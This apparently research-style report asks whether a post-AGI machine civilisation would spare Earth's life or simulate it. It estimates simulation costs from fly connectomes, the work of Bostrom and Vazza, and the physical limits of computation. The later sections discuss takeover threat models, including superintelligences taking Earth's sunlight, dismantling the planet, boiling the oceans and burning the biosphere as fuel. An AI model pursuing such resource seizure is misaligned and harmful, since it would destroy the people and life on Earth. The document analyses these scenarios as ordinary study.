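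Minnick and colleagues put a fly's measured wiring in a simulated body, and the fly reached 95% of the 32 odour sources they had placed among walls. When they shuffled the network so that each neuron kept its number of connections but changed partners, the fly reached only 18%. The measured wiring clearly matters, but it contributed less than these figures suggest, because the body had its own walking controller and a handwritten rule compared the odour on the two sides and turned the fly. The connectome determined how strongly the odour attracted the fly and how vigorously each leg moved.

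The researchers also stimulated 15 nerve pathways whose role in living flies is known, and seven passed every test. One of the seven makes a fly extend its mouthparts when it tastes sugar. That success is the least surprising, because earlier modellers had set the strength of a synapse so that sugar would have this effect. The failures had several causes:

- **Missing electrical connections.** The neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump could not activate the neuron that works the jumping muscle. In a real fly, electrical junctions help to link them, and the connectome records only chemical synapses. When the researchers added a connection by hand, the pathway worked.
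- **No background activity.** Some steering neurons turn a fly by quieting the legs on one side. The simulated network was silent at rest, so they had nothing to quiet.
- **Wrong strengths and signs.** An odour set off 68% of the cells that store memories of smells, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly. The model treated one class of synapses as far too strong. It also treated two cells that calm the memory cells as exciting them, because the classifier had misjudged their chemical.

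The last fault, a single wrong number, also disrupted learning. After the researchers paired an odour with a punishment signal, the simulated fly avoided the odour, as a real fly would. But it avoided the odour just as much after punishment with no odour present, so it had not learned to link the two. Once the researchers cut the overactive synapses to 15% of their strength, the fly learned to avoid the odour only if it had experienced both together.

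Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a simulation is correct, particularly if its makers trained it to behave well. Minnick and colleagues describe an experiment in which other researchers connected a worm's wiring diagram to a simulated fly body through a decoder trained to imitate real flies, and the body walked like a fly. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) puts the fly's own wiring into a controller trained by reinforcement learning, so it is also hard to tell how much of the walking comes from the wiring.

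The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons. Neuroscientists published its wiring in 1986, and models based on it reproduce some of the worm's behaviours. But measurements of how signals spread through living worms differed from what the wiring predicted. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded more than about half of the worm's neurons at once. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) lists the lack of complete biological data to check simulations against as one of the central barriers to simulating nervous systems. The review *Connectomes* calls a simulation built from a wiring diagram "a twin of the wiring" rather than of the living brain.

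### Why today's limits are weak evidence

None of this shows that a far more capable civilisation would fail. Most of the simulated fly's faults arise because nobody has yet made the necessary measurements, and adding one missing connection repaired the jump. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that a shortage of data is the main limit on such models, and the data are getting cheaper. Mapping one neuron cost about $16,500 for the first worm connectome and costs roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on copying brains into computers. The progress of so few people over a few decades is weak evidence of what machines could do in a thousand years.

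Some limits would remain for any civilisation. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a living mammal's brain will stay extremely difficult, because of physical constraints that do not apply to mapping dead tissue. The machines might get around this by learning from small animals how structure determines activity and applying that to large ones, but it is not known whether this would work. Present simulations are better evidence about which measurements matter, since they show that neither a genome nor a wiring diagram is enough.

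### What chaos rules out

Suppose the machines have measured everything that matters and have the right laws. They still could not predict the planet's exact future for long, because many natural systems are chaotic, which means that tiny errors in the starting state keep growing. If an error of size δ₀ doubles every τ days, then after t days its size is

δ(t) = δ₀ × 2^(t/τ)

A forecast fails once the error reaches some size Δ that matters, which happens after

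T = τ × log₂(Δ/δ₀)

The length of a reliable forecast grows only with the logarithm of measurement accuracy. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately then extends the forecast by about ten doublings, or twenty days, and measuring it a trillion times more accurately extends it by only about eighty days. The two-day doubling time is illustrative, and it overstates the gain because small disturbances in real weather grow faster than large ones. Within a year, the simulated storms would strike the wrong islands, and different animals would meet, mate and be born than in reality.

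*AI Needs Us?*, an online essay arguing that a superintelligence would have to keep people alive, illustrates the same point with billiard balls. Predicting the ninth collision requires allowing for the gravity of a person standing beside the table. Predicting the 56th requires accounting for every elementary particle in the universe, according to a calculation the essay attributes to the physicist Michael Berry. The essay concludes that even a superintelligence might be unable to cope with a human society.

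This is right about the path of one ball. But a player who wants to know how often a hard break pockets a ball doesn't need the path. They can play a thousand breaks and count. The machines could likewise run a simulation many times from slightly different starting states and count how often something happens. If it happens in a fraction p of N runs, the typical error in the estimate is

√(p(1 − p)/N)

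With 10,000 runs and a p of 0.3, the error is about half a percentage point. Thornburg and colleagues used their 50 simulated bacteria this way. Chance events made every cell different, so they predicted both how a cell divides its contents on average and how much its daughters vary.

Chaos limits forecasts of what will happen on a particular planet, but it is still possible to study what tends to happen on similar planets by running a simulation many times and counting the outcomes. These counts are reliable only if the model is correct, because more runs reduce sampling error but not errors in the model.

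### What irreducibility rules out

Computational irreducibility, an idea associated with the scientist Stephen Wolfram, is a different obstacle. The only way to find out what some processes do is to run them step by step, even if their starting state is known perfectly.

A row of black and white squares can show the difference. The first row has one black square, and the colour of each square in later rows depends on the squares above it. Under one simple rule, a square is black if exactly one of its upper-left and upper-right neighbours is black. The millionth row can then be calculated from a formula, without working out the rows in between. Under a slightly different rule, which Wolfram numbered 30, the pattern looks random. Nobody has found a formula for its middle column or proved that none exists, so even this textbook example may have a shortcut.

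*AI Needs Us?* argues that if human society is irreducible, a superintelligence would have to trace every interaction to know what people will do, so it would need people to observe. This does not follow, because irreducibility means only that the steps have to be carried out, whether in neurons or transistors. A simulation carries them out, so irreducibility is a reason for the machines to simulate people rather than look for a formula.

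A post-AGI civilisation would have a reason to keep natural life if it ran faster than a simulation of it. At present, this is true of the smallest cell: a syn3A bacterium takes 105 minutes to divide, while simulating the process takes most of a week. Whether machines could simulate a whole biosphere faster than it runs in nature depends on their hardware and the level of detail they need.

A process can be irreducible at one level of detail and easy to predict at another, so a post-AGI civilisation may not need much detail. There may be no shortcut to computing the path of every molecule in a bottle of gas, but a schoolbook equation gives the pressure. Biology has some regularities of this kind. For example, the size of an island roughly predicts how many species it supports.

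The essay also appeals to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given set of data. A human life might have no description shorter than itself. But this would only stop the machines from compressing a record of it, and they could still store the record at full length.

### People as irreplaceable data

The essay's main argument can still hold after these corrections. Suppose a superintelligence wants to learn as much as possible. Its model of humanity will always leave something out, and if it destroys humanity, it can never find out what. The essay concedes that an approximate model might be good enough for routine purposes, but a small invention or a change in culture could make it inaccurate. The superintelligence would therefore keep people as the one source it cannot replace.

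One reader objected that, by the same argument, a machine that wanted as much knowledge as possible would turn people into computers to calculate more digits of pi, since the only way to learn those digits is to compute them. The essay's author answered that the machine would prefer complex subjects such as humanity to simple ones such as pi. That adds an assumption about the machine's values, and a machine with different values would have no reason to share the preference.

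Another reader agreed that the machine would need some real people to calibrate its simulations (adjust them until they match real people), but argued that it could do without people afterwards. The author doubted that the calibration could succeed. A reply to the author argued that even if people could be simulated, the machine would still need the originals to verify the results. This is only partly right, because the machine could hold back part of its record while building the model and later test the model on that part, which doesn't require anyone alive. But this would test the model only under conditions that occurred while the machine was recording. An old record may not show, for example, how people would respond to a disease that has never existed.

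Zanichelli and colleagues give an example of how a record can mislead. A language model trained on someone's diary can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but it would probably invent a plausible answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions. If the writer is dead, there may be nobody who can tell that the answer was invented.

More observation does teach the machines less and less. When they estimate an average, such as the length of a whale's dive, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of whales, so halving it takes four times as many. Rare events last longer as a source of surprises, but these run out too. The statistician I. J. Good published a simple estimate, which he credited to Alan Turing, of the chance that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has seen before:

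chance of something new ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

If the machines have caught ten million insects and seen a thousand species only once, the next insect has about a one in ten thousand chance of belonging to a new species. They would have to decide whether that chance justifies catching another insect.

The estimate assumes that the insects come from a fixed population. But people keep inventing things, and evolution keeps producing new traits, though more slowly. The value of observing them therefore need not fall to zero, only towards the value of observing the latest events. Even if observation always yields new information, that information can be worth less than the other uses of the planet.

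### When continued watching wins

Continued observation is better than simulation if the civilisation wants to know this planet's exact future. Its motive might be curiosity about particular animals, or caution. Suppose the inhabitants build starships within a thousand years in 30% of a million simulations. A civilisation that feared rivals would want to know whether and when the real inhabitants will build them, which it couldn't learn from the simulations. It would have to keep watching, or end the uncertainty by destroying the inhabitants.

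Observation is also better than simulation while the model still needs checking. The machines would make a prediction, compare it with the living original, and correct the model where the two disagreed. Researchers found the fault in the simulated fly's learning only because they ran the right comparison and already knew how real flies behave, so a civilisation that had destroyed its flies might never have found it.

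How much life the machines would have to keep depends on which models they want to test. A few jars of flies are enough for a model of how flies learn, and one island may be enough for a model of how birds compete. But they would need the whole planet to test a model of how forests, oceans and climate affect one another over ten thousand years.

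## Estimating what a simulated biosphere would cost

The computing power a simulation needs depends more on its level of detail than on the size of what it simulates. *Simulation Inferences*, an essay by the writer Gwern Branwen, compares the computing power needed by several emulators, which are programs that make a modern computer behave like an old machine. An early emulator of the Nintendo Entertainment System ran on a 25 MHz processor, but it was somewhat inaccurate and people had to modify the games. A much more accurate one needs 1,600 MHz. A simulation of *Pong*, a 1972 game and the simplest of these examples, needs the most computing power because it tracks individual transistors. It produces at most ten frames a second on a 3,000 MHz processor, so it would need about 15,000 MHz to keep up with a television.

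### From populations to molecules

The estimates below are of the operations needed to simulate one second of life on Earth, at four levels of detail. They are original to this report, and most of their inputs are round guesses.

Suppose the machines simulate only populations, not individual organisms. They divide the Earth's surface into 5 × 10⁸ squares of one square kilometre, track 10,000 species in each, and update every population once an hour. At 100 operations per update, they need about 10¹¹ operations a second, which one present-day graphics processor could easily perform.

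In a simulation at the level of organisms, insects account for most of the computation. A commonly quoted figure is that 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. Minnick and colleagues' simulated fly has 172,433 neurons and advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond. At ten operations per neuron per step, one fly requires about 2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second, and all the insects together require about 2 × 10²⁹. This version still models plants and microbes as simple populations.

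The best guide for cells is the simulation of the minimal bacterium syn3A, which used about 300 processor-hours to cover 105 minutes of the cell's life. If each processor performs 10¹³ operations a second, simulating one second of one cell takes nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations. *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* (Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell, 2015) puts the number of living cells at about 5 × 10³⁰, which brings the total to about 10⁴⁶ operations a second. Better software would lower this figure, but syn3A is far simpler than almost any cell in nature.

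A molecular-level simulation would track individual atoms. Landenmark and colleagues put the mass of all living things at about 2 × 10¹² tonnes, which contains roughly 2 × 10⁴¹ atoms. Chemical bonds vibrate so fast that the simulation would have to advance in steps of about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds. At 1,000 operations per atom per step, the simulation would need about 2 × 10⁵⁹ operations for each simulated second.

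The table converts these counts into power, assuming that the simulation runs at the same speed as real life and that each operation erases one bit at the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit.

| Level of detail | Operations per simulated second | Least power at 300 K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Populations | 10¹¹ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts |
| Organisms (insects only) | 2 × 10²⁹ | 6 × 10⁸ watts |
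| Cells | 10⁴⁶ | 3 × 10²⁵ watts |
| Molecules | 2 × 10⁵⁹ | 6 × 10³⁸ watts |

Each step down in scale, from insects to cells to molecules, multiplies the power needed by at least ten trillion. One power station could run a simulation of the insects. Simulating the cells would take nearly a tenth of the Sun's output, which would require a Dyson swarm, and simulating the molecules would take the output of more than a trillion Suns.

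Any of these figures could be wrong by a factor of a thousand without changing which levels a civilisation would have enough energy to simulate. An ordinary arithmetic operation erases many bits instead of one, which might multiply the power by a hundred. Sending the waste heat to somewhere at 3 K would divide it by a hundred. Running the simulation more slowly reduces the power but not the total energy, since the watts in the table are also the joules for each simulated second. Reversible computing could reduce the energy much further, but the machines would still have to carry out all the operations.

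### Bostrom's estimate for human history

The best-known estimate of this kind covers people and little else. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) argued that advanced civilisations might run so many simulations of their ancestors that most minds like ours would be simulated. To show that such simulations are feasible, he estimated that realistically simulating all human mental history would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations.

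Bostrom first estimated how much computation one brain needs. Engineers have reproduced what a piece of the retina does, and scaling up from that gives about 10¹⁴ operations a second for the whole brain. Counting synapses and how often they fire gives 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷. Simulating the senses adds almost nothing, because they deliver only about 10⁸ bits a second. If 100 billion people have lived for an average of 30 years each, that makes about 10²⁰ seconds of human life. Multiplying this by the operations per second for one brain gives a total of 10³⁴ to 10³⁷ operations, ten times Bostrom's own range of 10³³ to 10³⁶. The discrepancy doesn't affect his argument, because he allows for an error of several orders of magnitude.

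At 300 K and one bit per operation, 10³⁶ operations need about 3 × 10¹⁵ joules, which a large power station produces in about a month. Bostrom compares this number of operations with a rough estimate of 10⁴² operations a second for a computer with the mass of a large planet. Such a computer could simulate the whole mental history of humanity by using a millionth of its capacity for one second.

These numbers are so low because the simulation leaves out most of the simulated people's surroundings. Bostrom requires only that the people notice nothing odd. The simulation can omit the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and include only as much detail about distant stars as a telescope would show. When someone is about to look through an electron microscope, the computer can invent a plausible image, since the person usually has no way to check it against the rest of the microscopic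 world. If someone notices a mistake, the simulators can edit that person's memory, or go back a few seconds and try again.

A civilisation that wants to learn about beetles can't save computation by simulating a forest only while someone looks at it. Today's beetles are the result of competition, which would stop in such a forest whenever no one was looking. The computer could still invent a convincing beetle whenever someone turned over a log, but it would base the beetle on what the civilisation already knew, so the civilisation would learn nothing from it.

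According to the figures in the table, the planetary computer could simulate every insect on Earth trillions of times faster than real life. But it would simulate all living cells about 10,000 times slower than real life, and it would need about six billion years to simulate one second of activity in their molecules.

### Vazza's three cases

In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025), the astrophysicist Franco Vazza reached the opposite conclusion from Bostrom's by estimating what it would take to simulate physics rather than brains. He calculated the maximum information that a region of space can contain, then the minimum energy needed to write that information into a computer.

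For the first step he used a limit due to the physicist Jacob Bekenstein. An object of radius R and total energy E (including the energy in its mass) can contain at most

I = 2πER / (ħc ln 2)

bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c the speed of light. The limit comes from the physics of black holes. Packing more information into the region would take so much energy that it would collapse. For the second step, Vazza multiplied the number of bits by the Landauer limit at 2.7 K, the temperature of the radiation that fills space. He did this for the visible universe, for the Earth at the finest scale known to physics, and for a coarser Earth.

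| Case | Smallest length | Information | Least energy to write it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visible universe | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ bits | 8.9 × 10¹⁰¹ joules |
| Earth at full resolution | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ bits | 2.55 × 10⁵² joules |
| Earth at low resolution | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ metres | 1.65 × 10⁵¹ bits | 4.3 × 10²⁸ joules |

The first case is impossible because the visible universe contains only about 10⁷¹ joules. In the second, the simulators would have to convert more than 100,000 Suns entirely into energy before the simulation could start, and then use roughly as much energy again for every time step.

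In the third case, Vazza asked how coarse a simulated Earth could be before physicists living on it would notice. The IceCube detector at the South Pole records neutrinos, particles that can pass through the planet, with energies of up to about 10¹⁷ electronvolts. A particle of that energy has a wavelength of 1.2 × 10⁻²³ metres, so he concluded that the simulation must resolve lengths that small throughout the Earth. Writing the data would then take only as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes, which he agrees an advanced civilisation might be able to collect.

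Vazza concluded that no civilisation in a universe with our physics could run even this low-resolution simulation of Earth, whatever its technology. A neutrino crosses the simulation's smallest length in 4.1 × 10⁻³² seconds, so each simulated second takes more than 10³¹ steps. For the computer, Vazza considered a black hole about a nanometre in radius, which would be the fastest that physics seems to allow. Depending on its temperature, it would need between 4.2 × 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁵ seconds to simulate one second, or roughly 1.3 million to 95 million years. (The paper converts the smaller figure to 14 million years, which does not match its own number of seconds.) Running in real time would require at least 10⁶⁶ watts, vastly more than all the stars in the visible universe give off. Even with a time step of 10⁻²⁰ seconds, about the shortest interval anyone has measured, the black hole would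 run slower than real time.

Vazza's low resolution is still about ten trillion times finer than an atom, and he notes that it seems safely smaller than any process known to matter in biology. If only the time step were relaxed, to 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, which is short enough for chemistry, the same black hole would run the simulation between 8 and 560 times faster than the real Earth. That range is this report's own calculation from Vazza's speeds. The simulation would still need some 10⁴⁵ watts at room temperature, mainly because it tracks the Earth's iron core in as much detail as its forests. Living matter makes up about one part in three billion of the planet's mass.

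The Bekenstein limit is also a maximum. It gives the information needed to describe anything that could fit into a region, and the region's actual contents may need much less. For example, Vazza found in earlier work that fewer than 10¹⁸ bits are enough to describe how the large-scale pattern of galaxies evolves statistically, compared with 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ for the visible universe at full resolution. He doubts that anyone could cut the figures much for a simulation that is accurate at every scale. He is probably right, but a biologist wouldn't need such a simulation.

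### What the two sides disagree about

The journal that published Vazza's paper later printed a reply, Edge and Brown (2026), *Commentary: Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*. An online post that presents their case, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, accepts Vazza's three results as probably correct but denies that they count against Bostrom, who had already called simulating the whole universe down to the quantum level infeasible. On this view, the simulators only have to produce experience, much as a video game draws the surface of a wall without any molecules behind it, so they need not simulate atoms that nobody is measuring.

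Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, makes the same complaint and names Vazza's paper. He adds that even if simulators had the resources to run a comprehensive simulation, the same resources could run a far larger number of simplified ones.

The two sides disagree about whether the simulator must compute the underlying physics when people compare their observations. *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* concludes that it must, because many people can share a consistent world only if the simulator maintains a model of that world. Once some of them do physics experiments, the paper argues, the model has to cover the Earth down to very small scales. According to the post, this is only an assertion, and the simulator needs to be consistent only where somebody is looking. Vazza (2026) replied on Mastodon that he stood by his paper. He said he had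 tested the versions of the hypothesis that physics can test, and could find no way to test one in which only a single mind's experience exists.

Edge and Brown have the stronger argument in this dispute. A simulator can satisfy physicists at the South Pole by making up the few readings their neutrino detector would show, provided that the readings agree with one another and with those of other detectors. It doesn't have to simulate every neutrino that passes through the Earth's core.

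Life, however, is harder to fake than a neutrino detector. Bostrom admits one exception to filling in details on demand, for devices built to turn unseen microscopic events into results that people can check. His example is the computer, which a simulation may have to represent down to its individual logic elements. Living things do something similar, though nobody designed them to. A change to one molecule of DNA can spread through a population over thousands of generations without anyone observing it. For a particular lineage to evolve as its mutations would make it, the simulation has to include those mutations before anyone examines the animals. A useful simulated biosphere therefore needs far more detail than Bostrom's estimate allows, but far less than Vazza's assumes.

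### The DNA in the biosphere

Another approach is to estimate how much information processing life does. Landenmark and colleagues estimated the total amount of DNA by multiplying the number of cells in each group of organisms by the group's average genome length. The total was 5.3 × 10³¹ megabases, give or take 3.6 × 10³¹, where a megabase is a million base pairs. Plants hold about two thirds of it and microbes without a cell nucleus hold most of the rest, while animals hold less than 1%. All this DNA would weigh about 50 billion tonnes and fill a billion shipping containers. Cruder estimates, based on the DNA in soil and water and on the Earth's total organic carbon, were within about a factor of five of this figure.

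At two bits per base pair, that is about 10³⁸ bits, or 5 × 10²¹ times the size of the library described earlier, which held one genome per species. Most of the difference comes from copies. Landenmark and colleagues counted every copy as separate information because even identical clones interact with different surroundings. An archivist could store each sequence once, with a list of the differences between individuals.

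Landenmark and colleagues also compared the biosphere to a supercomputer, counting each DNA base that a cell transcribes, or copies into RNA, as one operation. If all the DNA on Earth were being transcribed at a typical speed of 30 bases a second, life would perform about 10³⁹ operations a second. They call this the biosphere's potential computing power, and expect the real rate to be much lower because most cells transcribe only a small part of their DNA at any moment.

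The true rate must be lower than 10³⁹ operations a second, because that rate would take more power than the Earth intercepts as sunlight. (The arithmetic from here to the end of the section is this report's own.) If each operation erased one bit at 300 K, 10³⁹ operations a second would need about 3 × 10¹⁸ watts, some 17 times the intercepted sunlight. Copying a base may not require erasing anything, but a cell breaks two energy-rich phosphate bonds for each nucleotide (the building block of RNA) that it adds, which takes roughly 10⁻¹⁹ joules. At 10³⁹ operations a second, that comes to 10²⁰ watts, nearly 600 times the intercepted sunlight.

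Photosynthesis sets a limit on the real rate, since it supplies nearly all the energy that living things use. Plants, algae and photosynthetic bacteria store about 10¹⁷ grams of carbon a year, over and above what they burn themselves. Each gram of carbon in sugar holds about 40,000 joules, which makes 4 × 10²¹ joules a year, or a little over 10¹⁴ watts. Even if living things spent all of it on transcription, they could add only

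10¹⁴ watts ÷ 10⁻¹⁹ joules = 10³³ nucleotides a second

That is a millionth of the potential rate. On average across all the DNA on Earth, cells would read each base at most about once every 15 hours. The true rate must be lower, since cells also have to make proteins, pump salts and move.

A computer that simulated 10³³ of these events a second would need about 3 × 10¹² watts for every bit it erased per event. Erasing one bit per event would take roughly a seventh of the power that humanity uses now, while erasing a thousand would take about 30 times the power that photosynthesis supplies. The power needed therefore depends on how much computation it takes to determine which nucleotide comes next.

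### Whether living matter is its own cheapest simulation

These figures bear on an old argument for leaving a planet alone. Matter follows the laws of physics without a computer to work them out, while a computer uses a great many physical events to represent a single one. So perhaps modelling a biosphere accurately would take more resources than the biosphere itself, and a civilisation that wanted an accurate model would keep the original.

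The most general form of the argument relies on the fact that a quantum computer with n qubits (the quantum version of bits) can't reproduce every possible state of a system with n + 1 qubits. A machine that could simulate any possible planet exactly, down to every particle, would therefore need at least as many parts as the planet.

But the machines only need to simulate one particular planet, and it is full of repetition. Computer science has a similar gap between the worst case and the usual one. For some kinds of puzzle, the only known way to be sure of solving the hardest examples is to search through an astronomical number of possibilities. Yet programs quickly solve many of the examples that arise in practice, because those have a structure the program can exploit. A full-sized physical copy of a planet exploits no structure, since it reproduces every atom of the core in order to get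 the forests.

*Simulation Inferences* accepts that a simulator must contain at least as much information as the world it simulates, but stresses that this doesn't mean it needs as many particles. Simulating the Earth with one atom for each of its atoms would be what programmers call brute force, a method that works but wastes nearly all the resources it uses.

For transcription, whether the argument succeeds depends on how much detail the computer simulates. A cell spends about 10⁻¹⁹ joules on adding a nucleotide, enough to erase about 35 bits at the Landauer limit. A computer can use less energy than the cell if it can represent the event by erasing fewer than 35 bits. A model that records only which base came next might do this, but one that follows the atoms could not. Copying one base takes a thirtieth of a second, or about 3 × 10¹³ time steps. With 100,000 atoms and 1,000 operations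 per atom per step, the computer performs about 3 × 10²¹ operations. Erasing one bit per operation takes about ten joules at the Landauer limit, which is about 10²⁰ times what the cell uses.

The table of power needs shows the same divide. All life on Earth runs on about 10¹⁴ watts. Simulating every cell would take some 300 billion times more. Simulating the insects as networks of neurons would take less than a hundred-thousandth of the power life uses, although the comparison unfairly favours simulation because this model omits the insides of cells and reduces the plants to numbers. Somewhere between the neuron network and the chemistry of the cell, simulation starts to need more power than life itself. Reversible computing might move that point to a finer level of detail.

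A biologist who needs molecular detail would therefore do better to keep living cells than to simulate them. This is a weaker reason to spare a planet than it seems, because the machines could grow the cells in jars and set up a small pond or a patch of forest inside a space habitat. However, they couldn't rewind a living pond as they could a simulation, and observing a century of change in it would take a century.

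### The largest savings

A civilisation can avoid using most of this power by simulating only the part of the biosphere it wants to study. A cubic metre of soil holds about 10¹⁵ bacteria. Simulating them all in as much detail as the syn3A model would take about 5 × 10⁹ watts, the output of several large power stations, compared with 3 × 10²⁵ watts for all the cells on Earth. The hard part is simulating the edges, where water, roots and new microbes enter. The machines could take these from a recording of the real planet, or from a simulation that models everything else at the level of populations.

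They can also avoid computing the same thing twice. In the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off according to the states of their neighbours, the same patterns appear often. *Simulation Inferences* describes Bill Gosper's Hashlife program, which stores each pattern together with what it turns into, then looks up the answer when the pattern appears again. This can make a run enormously faster. A simulated ocean could reuse results in the same way if a billion bacteria were in the same state. No two bacteria are ever in the same state atom by atom, but if the simulation tracked only a few dozen quantities for each one, such as size and food supply, a great many would be similar enough to share a result.

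A civilisation can reduce the computation needed for repeated runs in a similar way. To find out how often something happens, it may need 10,000 runs, which would take 10,000 times as much computation as one. If it wants to know what follows from a particular drought, it can simulate the years before the drought once, save the result and start all 10,000 runs from there.

Leaving out detail saves the most computation. Modelling networks of neurons instead of cells cuts the number of operations by a factor of about 5 × 10¹⁶, which no improvement in hardware is likely to match. The machines could run a detailed model of one cell under many conditions, record how it responds, and use those responses as rules in a coarser model. They could also skip anything that isn't changing. *Astrophysical Constraints on the Simulation Hypothesis for This Universe from a Biological Point of View*, a 2026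 preprint, proposes a simulation driven by events and by what its observers notice. Biologists could safely use only the event-driven part, but it would still help with the many microbes that lie dormant for years.

Simulating an island with ten billion insects, each as detailed as the simulated fly, would take about 2 × 10²⁰ operations a second. If every operation erased a hundred bits at 300 K, the simulation would use 60 watts, about as much as an incandescent light bulb.

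## Estimating what it costs to leave a living planet alone

A civilisation that can simulate an island's insects on 60 watts does not need the Earth's matter to run the simulation. It may still want the Earth for other purposes, but the less it would gain by taking the planet, the less reason it needs to leave it alone.

### Why matter and energy help with almost any goal

More computers would help a machine whether its goal was to prove theorems or to build cathedrals, but they take matter to build and energy to run. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* calculates the most computing a kilogram of matter could do under the laws of physics.

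Energy limits the speed. To perform an operation, part of the computer has to change from one state to a clearly different one. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for that change, which gets shorter as the part's energy increases. A computer with total energy E can therefore perform at most

2E / πħ

operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Dividing the energy among more parts does not raise the total, because each part then runs more slowly. If all the mass of a kilogram counts as energy, it amounts to 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Memory depends on how many distinct states the matter can take, and a kilogram in a litre of space can hold about 10³¹ bits.

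A computer at these limits would be a plasma at nearly 600 million kelvin. Even with only one error per ten billion operations, removing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off. Lloyd also finds that a kilogram of ordinary cool matter, storing one bit in each atomic nucleus, could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

Even that lower figure is more than a simulated biosphere needs. Following every atom in every living thing takes about 2 × 10⁵⁹ operations for each simulated second, so a computer of 2 × 10¹⁹ kilograms could do it in real time. (Calculations in this section without a named source are this report's own.) The asteroid Psyche has about that mass, roughly three millionths of the Earth's, so nobody would have to take a living planet apart for the matter needed to simulate it. The computer would, however, have to be almost perfectly reversible,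 since otherwise it would need the power of more than a trillion Suns.

There are good reasons to expect that somebody in a large civilisation will want the Earth's sunlight, even if some machines have goals that need only a few gigawatts. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, by Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives two. If a company's AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. And an AI that wants to minimise its own effort might do so by building a second AI that doesn't share that preference. The rest of the civilisation could still forbid anyone to take the sunlight.

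### The Earth's sunlight and mass

The table gives the main things that a civilisation near the Sun would give up by sparing the Earth.

| What it gives up | Amount | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sunlight that reaches the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output |
| The Earth's mass | 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms | 3 × 10⁻⁶ of the Sun's mass |
| The mass of living things alone | 2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Earth's mass |
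| One month of expansion into space | About a third of a galaxy | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of the matter within reach |

The first share is the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth. The Earth blocks a disc of area πr², where r is its radius. At the Earth's distance d, the Sun's light has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². The Earth therefore receives r²/(4d²) of the light, or about one part in 2.2 billion.

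A civilisation with a Dyson swarm would have to do more than forgo the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* points out that collectors closer to the Sun than the Earth orbit faster than it does, so the civilisation would have to arrange them deliberately to keep a gap aligned with the Earth. The swarm would also give off waste heat as infrared radiation, which could overheat the planet. If the swarm lies inside the Earth's orbit and radiates evenly, the Earth receives about as much infrared from it as it normally receives in sunlight. With sunlight also coming through the gap, the planet gets roughly twice its usual energy, enough to warm it by about 50 °C, before counting further warming from extra water vapour in the air. The machines could prevent this by deliberately aiming the heat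 elsewhere.

Keeping only people alive would take much less power. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion need 800 gigawatts, one part in 500 trillion of the Sun's output. Growing their food the ordinary way would take at least a hundred times that, because crops turn around 1% of the sunlight they receive into food.

The living things themselves are worth very little as raw material. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates that they contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, uncertain by a factor of 1.7. Plants hold 450 billion tonnes, animals hold 2 billion, and all wild mammals together hold 7 million. Burning all this biomass would release about 2 × 10²² joules, as much as the Sun gives off in 60 microseconds.

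The same energy would keep present-day humanity running for about 35 years, so living things are a much more tempting fuel for machines that have only just begun to build. *But why would the AI kill us?* estimates, from memory, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day of sunlight on it, which is roughly right for land. Machines could ignore this fuel once they had left the Earth, but might not before then.

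The share of mass in the table also depends on what the civilisation can mine. The Earth is three millionths of the Sun's mass, but it is about half of all the rock and metal in the inner Solar System. Machines that can mine planets but can't yet lift matter out of the Sun would roughly double their supply by taking the Earth. Once they can mine the Sun, the Earth would add very little, because the Sun contains more than 4,000 Earth masses of elements heavier than helium.

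Taking the Earth apart uses energy too, because its own gravity holds it together. If its density were uniform, pulling all the pieces away from one another would take

3GM² / 5R ≈ 2.2 × 10³² joules

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Earth's mass and R its radius. The Sun gives off that much in about a week. The sunlight that reaches the Earth would take about 40 million years to supply it. Per kilogram it comes to 38 million joules, slightly more than burning a litre of petrol releases, while a small asteroid takes almost nothing to pull apart. The machines would probably start with asteroids and small planets, and build a large part of a Dyson swarm before they had the power to dismantle the Earth quickly. By then, the swarm might already have frozen or cooked the planet.

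### The cost of delay

Machines that began on Earth would probably lose more from the delay caused by leaving it alone than from giving up its sunlight or rock. Their first factories would be there, along with the ores, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that they could boil the oceans to cool their computers. Keeping the planet habitable would mean building more slowly at first, or moving industry into space before that was convenient.

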